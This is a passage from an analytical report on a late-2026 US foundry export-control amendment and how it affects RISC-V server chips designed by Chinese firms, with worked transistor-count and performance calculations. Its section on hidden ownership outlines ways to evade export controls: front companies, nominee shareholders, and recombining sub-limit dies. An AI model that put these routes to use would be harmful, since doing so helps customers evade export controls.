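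Suppose a company designs a 64-core RISC-V server processor for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. It has one die of 200 mm² and uses ordinary DDR5 memory instead of HBM. If the process fits 130 million transistors into each square millimetre, the estimate is:

200 × 130 million = 26 billion transistors

The 5-nanometre process brings the chip under the rule, so TSMC must initially presume it is an AI chip. Whether TSMC can overcome the presumption depends on the designer. Neither company in this example is on the Entity List.

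| Way to overcome the presumption | US designer | Chinese designer before 19 November 2026 | Chinese designer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | Yes, if on BIS's list | No | No |
| TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan and estimates the transistors | Yes, 26 billion is below 30 billion | Yes | No |
| An approved packaging company gives the estimate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Not presumed to be an AI chip | Not presumed to be an AI chip | Presumed to be an AI chip; licence needed |

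An approved US designer could also make a larger version, provided that it stays below the AI-chip limits. A designer without approved or authorized status would have to keep the transistor count within a set limit. Two of these dies in one package would have 52 billion transistors, above even the 2029 limit. A single 300 mm² die would have 39 billion and would not pass until 2029. If such a designer's chip failed the test, TSMC would have to treat it as an AI chip, and whether it needed a licence would depend on where TSMC sent it and to whom.

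The processor's performance is far below the thresholds for AI chips in entry 3A090.a. The entry uses "total processing performance", which is twice the number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, times the length of the numbers in bits. If each of the 64 cores completes eight 64-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle at 2.5 GHz, together they complete 1.28 trillion per second. The processor's total processing performance is then 2 × 1.28 × 64, or about 164. The entry's main threshold is 4,800, and its lower threshold, for chips with high performance for their size, is 1,600. The Chinese designer could use this calculation to support a licence application, but not to overcome the presumption at the foundry.

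The instruction set doesn't affect any of these calculations. An Arm processor of the same size from the same designer would get the same result, as would a RISC-V chip built around XiangShan's public RTL. A Chinese designer can obtain an open core without an export licence and still need an export licence for the wafers.

The change matters just as much at 12 nanometres, the process SpacemiT uses for its V100 server chip. That process fits about 30 million transistors per square millimetre, so even the largest die that standard lithography machines can print, about 858 mm², would contain only 26 billion. Before November, virtually any single-die 12-nanometre chip could therefore pass the transistor-count test, and an unlisted Chinese designer could have it made abroad if an acceptable company packaged it. The same chip now probably needs a licence.

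The effect may be largest for Alibaba's 5-nanometre C950. If TSMC makes it, TSMC now appears to need a licence from BIS for further wafers. If BIS refused, Alibaba would still have a core almost as fast as the ones Arm withholds, but would have to redesign the chip for a Chinese factory and accept a slower clock or a smaller supply.

### Older processes and Chinese foundries

The foundry rule doesn't cover planar chips at 28 or 22 nanometres, which include most of today's RISC-V controllers and some chips that run Linux. StarFive's JH7110 is a 28-nanometre chip, as was XiangShan's first generation. An unlisted Chinese company can still order such chips from foreign foundries. It could also order them in China, where SMIC, Hua Hong and others have large factories for older processes. A foreign refusal would therefore do little lasting harm.

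For advanced chips, Chinese foundries are a weaker substitute. SMIC can make 7-nanometre-class chips, but without the newest lithography machines its costs are higher and fewer of the chips work. It also has to divide its limited supply of advanced wafers among Huawei's AI processors, phone chips and other customers' orders, and a RISC-V start-up has little chance of outbidding Huawei.

China may gain more advanced chipmaking capacity. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that Hua Hong was in line to take over some of SMIC's contracts for Huawei's advanced AI chips. It also reported that the United States had banned American manufacturers from supplying at least some Hua Hong facilities, although Hua Hong was not under trade sanctions. The United States can't make Chinese foundries refuse a Chinese customer, but it can slow their growth by restricting their equipment. Any advanced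 capacity that Hua Hong adds will probably go first to Huawei, but it might free some capacity at SMIC for smaller designers.

How much losing TSMC harms a server processor designer depends on the speed and volume it needs. A company that wants several thousand 12-nanometre processors for government computers could probably get them from a Chinese foundry, but one that wants to compete with Arm's newest cores needs a process that no Chinese foundry offers in large volume.

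### Hidden ownership

A foundry can measure a die more easily than it can discover who owns its customer. In a report on China's AI buildup, the House Select Committee on China found that Chinese companies use shell companies to evade foundries' checks. A legitimate company can have a similar structure. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) reported that more Chinese technology companies are setting up a corporate entity in Singapore and factories in Malaysia to weaken their association with China.

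The November amendment makes those two countries less useful for evasion, because a designer there can no longer rely on the transistor count, whoever owns it. A front company in Japan or Germany would be harder to stop, because it might claim authorized status or rely on the transistor count if it hid its Chinese parent. An investor could also put the shares in the name of a friend or employee, so that no parent company appeared on paper.

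Evasion should become harder as authorized status expires and more designers have to apply for approval, since BIS will then examine their ownership itself. Unapproved designers in countries outside the restricted groups will still be able to rely on the transistor count. A dishonest customer could order dies below the limit and later combine them. This is difficult because the foundry or an approved company must package the dies, so the customer never receives them bare, but someone could still remove finished chips from their packages and reuse them.

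The possible $1 billion penalty gives TSMC a strong reason to refuse doubtful customers, even where it could legally serve them. The control therefore restricts more than its wording requires, but this also hurts honest start-ups with unusual owners or little history.

### Shortages without a refusal

Foundry capacity was also scarce at the time of the RISC-V China Summit in October 2026, a month before the amendment. In an article on the event, 冀 called production capacity the industry's most urgent practical constraint. Some companies had orders for 60,000 units but had delivered only 20,000 to 30,000. These units could be chips or wafers, since the article uses the Chinese word *pian*, which can mean either.

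A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 300 dies of 200 mm², before allowing for defects. If the orders were for 60,000 server chips of that size, 200 good wafers would be enough. That is a tiny amount for a large foundry, so the delay would come from the designers' low place in the queue. If the orders were for 60,000 wafers, those would hold about 18 million such dies, far more than the current RISC-V server market could plausibly absorb. A maker of small controllers, however, might need that many wafers for a very large order.

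冀 attributed the shortage to foundries worldwide giving small and medium-sized designers lower priority than their largest customers. Global demand for AI chips has the same effect on designers that face no export restrictions. Late deliveries at Chinese RISC-V companies are therefore poor evidence that the controls work, since these companies would probably have to wait even if the United States lifted all of its controls.

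Controls and shortages can still make each other worse. A designer with access to TSMC, Samsung and SMIC can move to whichever has spare capacity, though it has to redo the chip's layout. If TSMC and Samsung need a licence to make its advanced chips, the designer has to queue at SMIC with other companies in the same position. A rule that might delay a chip by a year when Chinese factories have spare capacity could delay it much longer when they are full.
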